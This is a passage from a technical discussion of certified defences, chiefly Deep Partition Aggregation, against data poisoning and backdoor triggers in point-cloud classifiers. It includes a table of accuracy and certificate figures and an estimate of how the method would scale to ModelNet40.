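Suppose the ensemble classifies a point cloud of a pedestrian carrying the ball as "person" with a lead of 40 votes. The certificate shows that it would classify the same input, ball included, as "person" if it had been trained without the 15 poisoned samples. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) defines certified defences against backdoors in the same way, with the certificate applying to the triggered input.

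Unlike Deep Partition Aggregation, PointCert uses one fixed classifier to compare a pedestrian with the ball to the same pedestrian without it. If the ball would fool an ensemble trained on clean data, Deep Partition Aggregation's certificate could confirm the wrong answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) therefore states that the protection against backdoors assumes the trigger wouldn't work without poisoned training data.

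This assumption is reasonable for Xiang and colleagues' ball, because their search for its location requires only a slight effect on a clean surrogate. It is less safe for Tian and colleagues' attack, which reshapes objects to fool a clean classifier.

The advantage of this defence is that its certificate doesn't depend on the type of trigger. The certificate is the same for a rotation, a bend or an intensity shift as for a ball if the attacker poisons the same number of samples. But a trainer has to apply the defence from the start, so it can't help a company that has bought a finished model.

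#### Too few clouds to divide

Each model trains on only a small part of the data, and accuracy falls as the number of parts grows. Levine and Feizi tested the method on images. The table gives the clean accuracy of the vote and the largest number of training images an attacker can add or delete while at least half of the test images still have a correct, certified answer.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified changes for half the test images |
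|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9 | 448 |
| CIFAR-10, everyday objects | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, everyday objects | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7 | 5 |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2 | 20 |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9 | 4 |

The traffic sign dataset, with 43 classes, is the closest match to ModelNet40. When it is split among 50 models, each model gets about 18 images per class, and half of the test images have a certificate that covers 15 poisoned samples. With 100 models, each gets about nine images per class, and accuracy drops sharply.

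Xiang and colleagues' training set had 8,843 clean clouds in 40 classes. Splitting it among 50 models would leave each with about four clouds per class. Certifying an answer against 15 added samples would take at least 30 models, and with 30 they would all have to agree after training on about seven clouds per class. Certifying against larger attacks is not feasible. *PointBA*'s 5% poisoning rate would alter about 490 samples in ModelNet40, so the winning class would need a lead of nearly 2,000 votes, with one vote per model.

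The method suits larger datasets better. Wang and Feizi found that the number of models a dataset can support depends on its size relative to the amount of data the task needs. They tested the defence on 1.28 million small images and made each model narrower as the number of models grew. Training 16 narrow models took 2.9 hours and training one wide model took 5.3 hours, but the narrow models took nearly six times as long to classify the test images. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger certificates from the same data by using each sample in several models in a controlled way.

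Levine and Feizi also describe a version for attackers who can change only labels. Each model can then learn from all the data without labels, and takes labels only from its own part. On CIFAR-10, 50 such models reached 90.9% accuracy, and half of the test images had certificates against 25 changed labels. These certificates would cover an attacker who relabels pedestrians already carrying balls, but not one who adds the balls to the training clouds.

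No one seems to have published a test of Deep Partition Aggregation on point clouds. A company with millions of labelled objects recorded by its own vehicles could run a more useful test on that data than is possible with ModelNet40.
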